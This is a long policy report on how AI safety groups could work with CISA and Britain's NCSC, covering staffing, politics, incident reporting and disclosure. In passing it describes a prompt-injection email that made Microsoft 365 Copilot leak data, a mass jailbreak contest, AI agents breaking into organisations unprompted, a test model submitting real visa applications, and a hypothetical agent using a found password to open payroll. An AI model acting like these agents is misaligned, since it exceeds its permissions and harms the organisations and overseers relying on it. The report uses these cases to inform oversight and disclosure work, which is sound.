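| Gives defenders three months first | 3 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Finishes three months sooner, with the same delay | 3 months | 9 months | 3 months |
| Gives defenders six months first | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Gives defenders six months, but spies steal the model after one | 6 months | 1 month | 1 month |

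Building faster increases the head start only when *D* is longer than *L*, and only if the rival doesn't speed up in response. If both countries finish their models three months sooner, *L* stays the same and everyone has less time to make the models safe. Preventing theft, which is work CISA understands, can add months to the head start without making anyone train a model sooner.

The formula doesn't account for safeguards, which a developer can add to a model before release to stop most people from using it to hack, giving defenders more time. It also doesn't account for the chance that a rival's model might find different flaws. And a head start is only useful if defenders can fix the flaws in that time, which many can't. Salt Typhoon exploited flaws that the makers already knew about, so phone companies would have gained more from installing existing updates than from a model that finds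 new flaws. Volt Typhoon did use zero-days, so better models would have helped more against it.

Critics of early access have a good reply even when defenders do need it. A government that gives its attention and contracts to whichever company has the best hacking model rewards that company for building it first. The case for early access also renews with each model, because each one finds flaws that the previous one missed. Once hospitals and power companies rely on the latest model for protection, a proposal to pause development will sound like a proposal to leave them undefended.

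Supporters can answer that China will build such models anyway, and that refusing to use American ones would only help Chinese hackers. They can add that early access gives a developer a respectable reason to delay a profitable release. Both points are sound reasons to give defenders a model that already exists, but not to train the next one sooner. CISA could make this distinction clearer by judging early-access schemes on how many flaws get repaired, and by including models that are good enough for the job even if a newer one scores higher.

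### What the two countries could still share

In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union agreed to work together on the risks of advanced AI. Later that month it was not among the countries that endorsed the joint guidelines on secure AI development. Nobody has published an account of whether the agencies behind the guidelines invited it. An invitation would have been surprising, since several of them had issued their first warning about Volt Typhoon six months earlier.

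China's absence made little practical difference, because Chinese developers can read the guidelines like anyone else. The larger drawback is that cybersecurity officials are among the people least likely to talk to their Chinese counterparts, even though they would have to deal with an AI system that broke into computers in both countries. American complaints that Chinese companies copy US models make such talks even harder.

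A defensive measure is safest to share when it helps the recipient protect its own systems but not break into anyone else's.

| Measure | Could the US share it with China? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs that are already public | Yes, and it already does | Attackers can study the repair to find the flaw |
| Ways to contain AI agents during tests | Yes | Military teams could use them to develop hacking agents |
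| Advice on protecting model weights | Mostly | It makes American spying on Chinese developers harder |
| Tests of how well a model hacks | Only in outline | Developers could train models to do well on them |
| Flaws that nobody has repaired | No | China could use them before a repair exists |
| Warnings about an AI agent that has escaped control | Yes | Either side could lie about the cause |

Microsoft's experience shows the risk of sharing details of unrepaired flaws. It gave security companies, including Chinese ones, details of flaws shortly before publishing repairs, so they could protect their customers. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers to report flaws in their products to the government within two days. In July 2025, Chinese hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint around the time Microsoft was repairing them, and the company investigated whether its early warnings had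 leaked. It then stopped sending sample attack code to companies in countries with such rules.

Warnings about escaped agents are the most promising item in the table. In 2026 several American models broke into real organisations without instructions to do so, and a Chinese model could do the same. If one entered the network of a water company in Hawaii, investigators might correctly trace the intrusion to a server in China but wrongly blame Volt Typhoon. At the 2024 hearing Krishnamoorthi warned that malware activated in American infrastructure "could be an act of war". China could make the same mistake about an escaped American agent in one of its hospitals.

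A quick message to the victim could prevent this if it included when the agent escaped, which addresses it was using and how to block it. The State Department would have to negotiate the arrangement, but CISA could help decide what the message should contain. Because a government could also use such a message to disguise a deliberate attack as an accident, the victim should expect evidence it can check, such as the agent's logs, and an end to the intrusion.

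## CISA's capacity and political standing since 2025

CISA can still give orders to federal agencies, help victims of attacks and publish sound advice. It has fewer people to send to a water company than in 2024, and little visible influence on the White House's AI policy. Some of this damage may be temporary.

### Staff and money

CISA had about 3,400 employees when President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and about 2,400 by the end of that year. The federal civilian workforce shrank by roughly a tenth over the same period, so government-wide cuts explain only part of the loss.

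The administration asked Congress to cut $495 million from CISA's fiscal 2026 budget and eliminate nearly a third of its positions, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). Congress settled on a cut of around $300 million. The White House requested about $2.49 billion for fiscal 2027, $386 million less than CISA received in 2025. Congress had not decided on that request by early December 2026, and a temporary funding law was keeping the government open until 11 December.

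Axios reported a much larger cut in the 2027 request, of up to $707 million and 766 jobs. The two figures presumably start from different baselines. If Congress had already cut $300 million, the smaller figure implies a further cut of less than $100 million. The larger cut would eliminate about a quarter of the remaining jobs. Neither figure is a forecast, because Congress rejected part of the first request and may do the same again.

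### Vacancies at the top

CISA has had three acting directors since January 2025 and no director confirmed by the Senate. Trump's first nominee, Sean Plankey, withdrew in 2026. The second, Michael LoSapio, heads security at Palantir, a data analysis company that does a lot of work for the military and intelligence agencies.

At his hearing on 19 November, LoSapio avoided questions about CISA's budget and staffing and denied that the events of 6 January 2021 were an attack on the Capitol, according to *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* (Geller, 2026). Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, then planned to delay a vote on him. A CISA spokesperson defended LoSapio's technical expertise and experience in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026).

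CISA has also lost many of the leaders below its director. Those who left in 2026 include its chief information officer, the leader of its cybersecurity division and its head of human resources. Its infrastructure security chief moved to the White House cyber office in June (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD*). The chief AI officer left in 2025, and CISA hadn't appointed a successor by May 2026. That vacancy matters most to AI safety advocates because it leaves them without an obvious contact at the agency.

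### What still works

In late August 2026 CISA stopped offering six types of free security assessment to infrastructure operators. It described the services as redundant, though it was also short of staff. James Lewis, a former US cyber diplomat, told McKay that some local water utilities have around 12 employees, one of whom handles cybersecurity in his spare time. A utility that small probably can't replace a free assessment by hiring a security firm, as a large bank can.

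State and local governments also lost federal funding for their threat-sharing centre in 2025, and the centre now charges for membership (Lohrmann, 2025, *Revisiting CISA Priorities for FY2026 and Beyond*).

| Work | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Binding directives to federal agencies | Continues; CISA issued a major one in June |
| Help after a break-in | Continues, including for attacks that used AI agents |
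| Joint guidance with other agencies | Continues |
| Free assessments for infrastructure operators | CISA ended six types in August |
| Threat-sharing centre for states and cities | No federal funding since 2025 |
| Work on testing AI models | The June executive order requires it; CISA's capacity is doubtful |

Lewis thinks CISA no longer functions, which seems too strong. The agency rewrote the government's rules on security updates in June and has since responded to numerous attacks. In September, it joined the FBI and foreign agencies in advising service providers on how to communicate during outages, as Edwards (2026) describes in *CISA, Partners Issue Guidance on Outage Communications*.

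CISA has also continued to issue advice on AI. In October it co-wrote the Key Practices on control incidents with NIST and the NSA. Its alert of 30 November urged organisations to contain AI-driven intrusions faster. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reported that the agency recommended tighter access controls and "advance authorization". Authorising a response in advance makes sense because an AI agent could cross a network before staff can get permission to disconnect it.

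These publications are useful, but they make CISA's capacity look greater than it is. A few good people can write an alert that thousands of organisations read, and several agencies can share the work on joint guidance. But inspecting water utilities takes staff in every region, and CISA has cut its regional staff.

### Plans to rebuild

CISA now wants to replace many of the people it lost. In May its acting director, Nick Andersen, told staff that it would hire more than 300 people, and in September he promised hundreds of new employees soon. Sabin reported that by November about 400 candidates were going through hiring or security clearance, and that CISA planned at least 600 more hires.

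If all the new hires arrived and nobody else left, CISA would have roughly as many employees as in January 2025, but the new hires wouldn't have the same experience or contacts as the people who left. The White House has also asked Congress for a budget that would eliminate hundreds of posts. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, called the combination "deeply confused".

Andersen is looking for generalists. "I need people that can pivot from day to day," he said in September, according to *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* (Geller, 2026). This is sensible for an agency that may deal with a pipeline one day and a hospital the next, but it won't give CISA many people who can judge whether a test for deception in an AI model was any good.

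Starks noted that CISA's October strategy, *CISA 2030*, is ten pages long and mostly reaffirms what the agency already does. Its three headings are leading national cyber defence, protecting the most important infrastructure, and helping the country withstand attacks. CISA promised to begin reviewing its services within 60 days, explain within 180 days how it would carry out the strategy and measure the results, and report on progress after a year. The 180-day deadline falls in late April 2027, so advocates still have time to suggest work on AI.

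CISA's new strategic plan offers very little to build on. *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) reports that it mentions AI only briefly. *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it does give CISA the task of leading national analysis and coordination to secure new technologies, including "superintelligence". This is a large commitment for an agency that had gone more than a year without a chief AI officer.

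The strategy also relies on advisers in CISA's ten regional offices, but Brooking told McKay that the 2027 budget request would cut most or all of the agency's remaining field operations for infrastructure operators. CISA can't carry out that part of the strategy if Congress accepts the request.

On 2 November Andersen sent senior staff a memo with goals for fiscal 2027. *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA will concentrate on risky dependencies between different kinds of infrastructure, on disrupting major cyber threats and on weaknesses that affect many organisations at once. The memo also sets "information requirements", a list like those military commanders use to tell their staff which facts they need before making a decision. CISA's list covers major risks, the country's preparedness and the agency's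 own ability to respond.

The military vocabulary may reflect Andersen's career, which included intelligence operations, as CISA noted when it announced his appointment. A list of what leaders need to know is a reasonable tool for an understaffed agency because it helps people see what they can leave for later, and it isn't evidence that CISA is preparing to attack anyone.

### The dispute over election misinformation

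CISA's political trouble began with its work on false claims about elections, a small part of what the agency did. Around the 2018 and 2020 elections, state and local officials sent it social media posts that they believed contained false information about voting, such as the wrong date for an election. CISA forwarded the posts to the platforms. It also published a web page correcting rumours about how elections worked.

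After the 2020 election, CISA published a joint statement from election officials calling it the most secure in American history. Trump, who was claiming that fraud had cost him the election, fired the agency's director, Chris Krebs, five days later. A source familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that he still associates CISA with Krebs rather than with power plants or phone networks.

A 2023 report by the House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff made a broader accusation, that CISA had become central to a government effort to censor Americans online. CISA replied that it had never censored anyone. When it forwarded a post to a company, it said that it wasn't asking for any particular action and that the company should apply its own rules. CISA had stopped forwarding posts by the 2022 elections. McKay notes that Republicans also confused this work with other programmes at the Department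 of Homeland Security, including a short-lived advisory board on disinformation.

The courts never settled whether CISA's contacts with social media platforms were lawful. Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users sued the federal government, and in July 2023 a judge restricted the platforms' contacts with CISA and other agencies. An appeals court removed CISA from the order, then restored it a month later, finding that the agency had probably violated the First Amendment by encouraging the platforms to restrict speech. In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *Murthy v. Missouri*, without ruling on the First Amendment claim. The majority held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue because they hadn't shown that the government was likely to blame for the restrictions they complained about.

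Neither side can therefore claim that the courts proved it right. CISA did pass on complaints about lawful speech, and a company might hesitate to ignore even a polite message from a government agency. But CISA couldn't fine or regulate the platforms, which already had their own rules against false information about voting.

The second Trump administration also investigated CISA. In February 2025 CISA put 17 employees who had worked with election officials on leave while it reviewed its election work, and it never published the results. That April, Trump ordered an investigation of Krebs and an evaluation of everything CISA had done over the previous six years. No findings from the evaluation seem to have become public.

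The cuts went far beyond the work that caused the dispute, since about 1,000 people left and only a small number of them had worked on misinformation. The dispute also still weakens CISA's support in Congress and is behind Senator Rand Paul's opposition to renewing the 2015 Act. Advocates should be careful about asking CISA to deal with what chatbots tell voters, because that would reopen the dispute. Asking it to protect model weights from theft is much less likely to do so.

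### The White House task force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. CISA had been doing a similar job for cybersecurity but had no visible part in the new force, according to Geller (2026) in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*.

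Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief who is also temporarily running the White House cyber office, leads the task force. A former CISA official told Sabin that Clayton's cyber post could concentrate more authority in the White House. A senior administration official replied that Clayton's jobs overlapped and that he would hand over the cyber post to Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, once the Senate confirmed her. A White House spokesperson described the administration's approach as "whole-of-government".

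That doesn't really answer the complaint about CISA. Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. CISA already knows many of these operators, while a new group in the White House would have to build those relationships or rely on another agency's. CISA may be helping in private. It signed the Key Practices in October and the government's statement on weaknesses in encryption in December, so the administration hasn't excluded it from all AI work.

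The task force already has more influence over AI developers than CISA does. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with the President. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

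CISA and its partners had recommended independent auditors in the Key Practices but set no deadline. The task force secured similar commitments from six companies, with a deadline. These commitments are also voluntary, and nobody knows yet how thorough the audits will be. But a company has more reason to keep a promise to the President than to follow a recommendation from CISA. Advocates who want to shape the audits should talk to the task force, even though an intelligence chief leads it.

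### Access to the strongest models

Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. CISA wasn't among the first government agencies to get access, although Axios reported that other agencies were. Public accounts don't establish whether CISA got access later.

Under CISA's June directive, the deadline for fixing a flaw depends partly on whether an attacker could automate every step of an attack. A model like Mythos can suddenly make this possible, and an agency that can't use the model has to rely on what the developer or another agency tells it.

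Axios also reported in May that Andersen had joined early White House calls about the new models but had little influence on the response. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, said CISA would normally explain to policymakers how threats were changing and how industry was responding, but he thought it now lacked the "bench strength" to do so.

The executive order that followed in June gave CISA a formal role in setting up classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The Brennan Center questioned whether CISA had the staff for this and noted that the order didn't provide any. An expert quoted in IANS's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026) worried that the new programmes would be "administratively complete" without being effective. IANS added that CISA might have to use AI tools to evaluate frontier models because it lacked staff. That would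 be a poor way to look for misalignment, since the tools might have the same faults as the models they were testing.

An agency's formal role is also a weak guide to its influence. The order gave the Commerce Department only a consultative role in designing the tests, but within days Commerce used its export powers to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that neither the order nor the accompanying national security memorandum mentioned export controls. Commerce could act because it already had legal power over the company, which CISA lacked despite its larger formal role.

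*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report that called for the government to make AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency. The designation would give AI companies access to more federal services and give CISA a clear reason to ask for early access to models. But it wouldn't by itself let CISA give companies orders, and the agency is already struggling to serve the sectors it has.

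### Britain's NCSC in the same year

The NCSC had a much quieter 2026 than CISA and could warn the public about AI-assisted attacks without also facing questions about its own survival. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reported that the NCSC had found "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. The NCSC judged that the attacks were faster and cheaper than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would stop nearly all of them. CISA gave much the same advice a week later.

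Britain also divides the work differently. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models, and in April, the month Mythos Preview appeared, it published an evaluation of the model's hacking abilities. The NCSC could therefore draw on the institute's direct experience with the model. In the United States, CAISI could support CISA in the same way, but only if the two agencies share what they learn.

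The NCSC avoided CISA's political problem partly because the British government assigned a unit in a different ministry to monitor online disinformation. When civil liberties campaigners accused that unit of watching critics of the government, the NCSC wasn't involved.

The two agencies' resources are harder to compare because the NCSC's money comes largely from the intelligence agencies' shared budget, and Britain doesn't publish a full breakdown. Belonging to GCHQ probably protects the NCSC from sudden cuts, but it also makes a slow decline harder for outsiders to notice.

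### Which problems are peculiar to CISA

Like any small defensive agency, CISA has to compete with bigger organisations for money. The Pentagon requested about $15 billion for cyber activities in fiscal 2026, more than five times CISA's budget. The Brennan Center noted that the NSA largely escaped steep cuts, although it went through a leadership purge in 2025.

Skilled people are scarce elsewhere too. Britain's National Audit Office found in January 2025 that one in three cybersecurity jobs across the British government was vacant or filled by temporary staff. A defensive agency also has more trouble getting a leader's attention than an intelligence agency does. An intelligence chief can bring the President a secret about a rival, but when CISA succeeds, there is usually no incident to report.

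But these pressures don't explain why CISA lost a third of its staff. The Pentagon was just as large and technology companies paid just as well between 2019 and 2024, when Congress raised CISA's budget from about $1.7 billion to about $2.9 billion with support from both parties. The most plausible reason that CISA lost a much larger share of its staff than the rest of the government is the President's grievance over the 2020 election, which may not outlast his presidency.

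CISA still has supporters in both parties in Congress. MeriTalk reported in May that Don Bacon, a Republican, and James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, wanted Congress to prioritize restoring and expanding the agency's capabilities. Senator James Lankford, who is likely to become the senior Republican on its Senate committee, told Sabin he wants CISA to help federal agencies find flaws, install updates and make informed technology purchases. A fully staffed CISA could do this useful work well without ever examining whether an AI model was misaligned.

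## Ways to work with the agency and how each can go wrong

A safety organisation's options range from sending CISA a two-page comment to asking Congress to give the agency new powers over AI developers. Options that require more commitment usually offer more influence, but they make it harder to criticise the agency later.

| Option | Who can use it | Cost in independence | Sign that it is failing |
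|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on draft guidance | Anyone | Almost none | The final text leaves out the main point without explanation |
| Report AI flaws | Anyone who finds one | Low, unless the developer demands secrecy | Reports get no answer for months |
| Join exercises | Mostly agencies and companies that CISA invites | Low, though participants may have to keep discussions confidential | Every scenario has an outside attacker |
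| Lend or train experts | Groups with specialists to spare | Moderate, because a lent expert answers to the agency | The expert leaves and nobody takes over the work |
| Help write joint guidance | Organisations that the agencies invite | Moderate, because the organisation's name supports the whole document | Its proposals survive only as optional extras |
| Campaign for legal duties | Anyone, though US charities may lobby only to a limited extent | High if the campaign needs the agency's or the industry's support | Companies get the benefits while the duties wait |

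### Comments on drafts

Commenting takes a few days and needs nobody's permission. The British government received only 123 responses to its draft AI security code, which later became a European standard almost word for word. A careful comment from a small group could therefore have had a lasting effect.

The best current opportunity is to comment on the October 2026 paper on control incidents, which NIST, NSA and CISA labelled version 1.0. The agencies left several subjects for later, including how to score an incident's severity and how to use AI systems to test the controls around critical systems. Safety researchers know something about both. A comment is most useful if it offers wording that an official could adopt, for example that any incident in which an agent disables its own monitoring counts as severe.

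### Flaw reports and the public catalogue

Security researchers normally report a flaw privately to the product's maker and agree on a date to publish it, a practice called coordinated disclosure. CISA can step in if the maker doesn't answer. Published flaws usually get a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which the nonprofit MITRE runs with money from CISA.

The CVE catalogue already includes flaws in AI products. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI office assistant, leak a company's private data without anyone clicking a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, but it still gave the flaw a CVE number.

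The catalogue is much less suited to a model's behavioural tendencies, because each entry describes a weakness in a particular product that lets someone break its security rules. A model's deceptive report about whether it has finished a task may not break any of those rules.

The catalogue also depends on CISA's money. In April 2025 CISA extended MITRE's contract only at the last moment. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a plan to write the agency's role into law through the annual defence bill.

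Jailbreaks need their own reporting scheme. *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint project of the AI Security Institute and the NCSC, examined how far the methods for reporting software flaws would work for jailbreaks. The two bodies suggested principles for programmes that pay for jailbreak reports and for programmes that accept them without paying. They thought new bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic could be useful, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

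According to Professional Security, the advice drew partly on the institute's experience judging a public contest run by the company Gray Swan. Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded. No developer could fix each of those as a separate flaw, so a useful report has to describe a pattern.

Even ordinary flaws can go unfixed for a long time. In April 2026, more than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found with Mythos were still unpatched, according to a letter from Representative Latta's office. A safety group's report will have to compete with thousands of others for an engineer's attention.

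### The 2024 exercise

CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative held its first AI incident exercise in June 2024 at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry spent four hours on a simulated attack involving an AI system, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. They looked for ways to share information and for weaknesses in their response plans. CISA used the lessons in its AI playbook, which it tested in a second exercise that September.

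CISA limited the first exercise to incidents that endangered a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability and disrupted it badly enough to need intervention. The exercise would probably not have covered an agent that exceeded its instructions without disrupting the system.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a real case of this kind. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. In May and August 2026 it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

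A safety organisation could offer to turn this case into CISA's next exercise. Participants would have to decide who should tell the State Department, whether to stop every copy of the model, and how to search for similar cases. The agencies now recommend drills for control incidents, so the offer wouldn't seem strange. It would also be a good way for a nonprofit to join exercises that CISA has mostly filled with officials and companies.

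### Lending experts and sharing authorship

Agencies sometimes borrow specialists. The NCSC's Industry 100 scheme brings people in part-time while their employers keep paying them, and American law lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and some nonprofits. CISA had no chief AI officer for at least part of 2025 and 2026, so even one good specialist could have helped.

Outsiders may see such a loan as an attempt to buy influence. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics suspected that the fellows would steer policy towards their funder's concerns. Congress and the agencies needed the expertise, but the arrangement gave opponents of AI regulation an easy criticism to make.

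Experts inside government can also lose their jobs for political reasons. Khanna (2026), in a letter to the Commerce Department, cited press reports that the White House fired a former Anthropic researcher who led its AI testing centre in April 2026, and that the centre's head resigned in July. An organisation that relies on one friendly official can suddenly lose its access if that official leaves. Training a dozen of the agency's permanent staff would be less prestigious but would probably last longer.

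Helping to write guidance gives an organisation more control over the text but also associates the organisation with any parts it dislikes. The Stanford Center for AI Safety contributed to the 2023 guidelines, which put safety tests outside their scope. The NCSC's list of endorsers includes South Korea's National Intelligence Service, a spy agency. A contributor should get permission in advance to publish its disagreements.

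Evaluators have an extra conflict of interest. The October paper advises developers to work with independent auditors and evaluators, so an evaluation group that helped write the next version could profit from its own advice. The group should disclose this and let others draft that part.

### The NCSC and the AI Security Institute

Britain has the most developed partnership between a cybersecurity agency and people who study misalignment, though both partners are part of the government. The AI Security Institute looks for weaknesses in leading models, as it explains in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) can turn the institute's findings into advice for organisations that don't read technical evaluations.

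The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on 1 December 2026, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test the institute had built, a practice network with no deliberately planted flaws. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install updates within hours.

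The two bodies are also working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that a major incident could develop faster and spread further than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Ministers will consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament, to address loss of control and near-miss reporting. If they use it this way, British cybersecurity law will cover misalignment, and CISA's supporters could copy the approach.

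Most of the partnership's visible results still concern hacking and defence. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes pilots in which a joint centre of the NCSC and the science ministry tested frontier models in government cyber defence. The pilots helped to find and fix more than a thousand possible flaws. This is useful, but a cybersecurity agency would want this work anyway. If the hacking tests continue and the work on agent incidents produces nothing, the partnership will have narrowed the institute's interests without widening the NCSC's.

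Outside researchers also have a small opportunity to work with the NCSC. It recently added a chapter on AI to its research problem book, a list of questions it wants researchers to study.

### AI as critical infrastructure

In August 2026 Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed making AI the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector. The group's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) defines the sector broadly to include AI models and their weights, data centres, specialised chips, and the services that deliver AI to customers.

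The paper recommends that the President give the sector its own lead agency. Maksimov told Johnson that CISA made the most sense because of its legal mission and its experience managing eight other sectors.

A designation would give companies valuable services, often for free. Johnson lists help after an attack, security software and real-time threat intelligence. Kelly and Maksimov also want faster permits for new infrastructure, and they want the lead agency to help secure supplies by coordinating use of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry.

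In return, companies would have to report serious incidents under CIRCIA. Congress would direct CISA to set up a task force to audit the security of AI data centres and develop enforceable standards with the companies. Those standards would give the government more power over developers' security than CISA has now.

But the proposal would do more to protect the AI industry from attackers than to protect the public from AI. It mainly describes threats such as poisoned training data, stolen weights, copied models, sabotaged supplies, and attacks on the power and cables that data centres need. It would not require developers to test whether a model deceives people, or to delay one that does. Faster permits could also add to race pressure by helping companies build data centres sooner.

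The timing also favours companies, because the President could grant many of the benefits alone, while the enforceable standards would depend on Congress. Large developers would probably have to report incidents under the proposed CIRCIA rule even if no new sector were created. Some of the world's richest companies would also be asking for help from an agency that has just ended several free services for operators such as water utilities.

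The objection is not decisive, because thieves can use a stolen model to harm people who have nothing to do with its developer, and a hospital that relies on AI needs the data centre to stay online. Americans for Responsible Innovation also doesn't treat security as a substitute for safety rules. In a September letter to the Senate, it and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They also wanted states to keep the right to set stricter rules.

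Advocates could reasonably support the designation if its benefits and duties took effect together. They should be much less enthusiastic about a presidential memorandum that gave companies intelligence and faster permits but left the standards for later.

The proposal may also fail for bureaucratic reasons. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official whom Johnson quotes, predicted a fight over which agency would lead and noted that the space industry had sought a designation without success. He also pointed to ANCHOR-CI, a programme Homeland Security launched in July that lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors, so CISA might be able to bring in the main AI developers without creating a new sector. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official, thought CISA was well placed to lead but warned that the existing sectors were "all over the place" in how they functioned.

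### The Cantwell–Rounds letter

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed a different route on 13 October 2026 in a letter to Jay Clayton, who leads the White House task force, and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they asked for faster work on safety standards at NIST and CAISSI, and for more independent testing by CAISSI, the Energy Department and its national laboratories.

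*Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the senators want the government to test models for hacking ability, biological and chemical threats, escapes from test environments and other autonomous rule-breaking. They also want universities and other qualified outsiders to take part. This testing would address misalignment much more directly than anything in the critical infrastructure proposal, because the testers would examine the model itself as a source of danger.

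Johnson's article presents the letter as a call for mandatory standards and testing. However, the passages it quotes only urge the government to develop standards and expand testing, and don't state that companies must comply. Godoy reported a more explicit proposal, in which a group asked the administration for compulsory requirements that CAISI would develop and a new Commerce Department office would enforce. The requirements would cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models, or earn at least $500 million from AI. Companies would also have to pass a review to win government contracts.

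In November, the senators urged the White House to take "immediate action" on AI cyber threats (Political Wire, *Senators Urge ‘Immediate’ Action On AI Cyber Threats*, 2026), so the first letter had evidently not satisfied them. Still, a safety organisation that worries mainly about misalignment should put more lobbying effort into this route than into making CISA the lead agency for AI.

Testifying before the congressional committees that oversee CISA would also help. Witnesses at a House hearing on AI security in June included a Google executive, the head of the Frontier Model Forum and Jack Cable, who had helped lead Secure by Design (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

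### An agent that exceeds its instructions

Suppose a five-person evaluation group tests a widely used office agent on 500 ordinary tasks. In 15 of them, the agent does something nobody asked it to do. In 13 of those, it sends an email or edits an unrelated file. In the other two, it finds a password in a shared folder and uses it to open the payroll system. The observed rate is 3%, and the true rate on tasks like these is probably between 2% and 5%.

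The group can tell the developer, CAISSI, CISA, the public, or some combination of them.

| Who the group tells | What they can do | What they can't do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Change the agent for every customer | Judge its own product impartially | A secrecy agreement, or months of silence |
| CAISSI | Have specialists repeat the tests | Make the developer act | The results stay unpublished |
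| CISA | Warn federal agencies and infrastructure operators | Order the developer to make a repair | It deals only with the two password cases |
| The public | Limit the agent's access or stop using it | Repair the agent | Attackers learn how to exploit the behaviour |

Reports of a problem with an agent should normally go to its developer first, because nobody else can retrain it. The agencies recommend that developers create a channel for reports from affected outsiders, but many developers have been slow to do so. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that people who find jailbreaks often have no way to report them, that most existing reporting schemes require overly broad secrecy agreements, and that developers grade the reports by unclear rules.

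The group could lose its independence under such an agreement. METR's Chris Painter told Congress that OpenAI tightly controls who can examine its unreleased models, and that secrecy agreements prevent researchers from discussing parts of their work. METR accepts these terms in return for access it couldn't otherwise get. A group testing a product that anyone can buy has less to gain from such terms, and should refuse any condition that stops it from publishing its main result.

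CAISSI has the most relevant expertise in government, and its voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI may help it find out whether a newer model does the same thing. But it may not share what it finds. Senator Budd's office (2026) asked the White House in June about reports that officials had ordered the centre to stop publishing its test findings. The group should keep its own right to publish and not treat a report to CAISSI as a substitute for a public warning.

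CISA is a good place to report the two password cases, which resemble ordinary security problems. If it has the staff to look into the report, it could warn agencies using the agent not to keep passwords in shared folders. It would have less to offer on the unwanted emails, and the 2015 Act probably wouldn't protect the group for sharing them. The government's reporting arrangements are also changing. Hoefer notes that the White House task force has put Emil Michael, an under secretary of War, in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents. A report sent to a civilian agency may therefore end up with a military one.

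Going public would let customers protect themselves within days. It would also pressure the developer, whose lawyers may otherwise advise it to say little because a candid account of a failure could help someone sue. But a hasty announcement could exaggerate a result from 500 artificial tasks, and an attacker who knew that the agent uses any password it finds could plant one for it.

A sensible plan would be for the group to send the developer and CAISSI the full records on the first day, and send CISA the two password cases. The group could tell all three that it will publish in 45 days, the same period after which CISA may disclose a flaw if the maker doesn't respond. Retraining may take longer, but 45 days is enough for the developer to limit the agent's permissions and warn its customers. The group would then publish the rates and some advice for users, but leave out details that would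 help an attacker.

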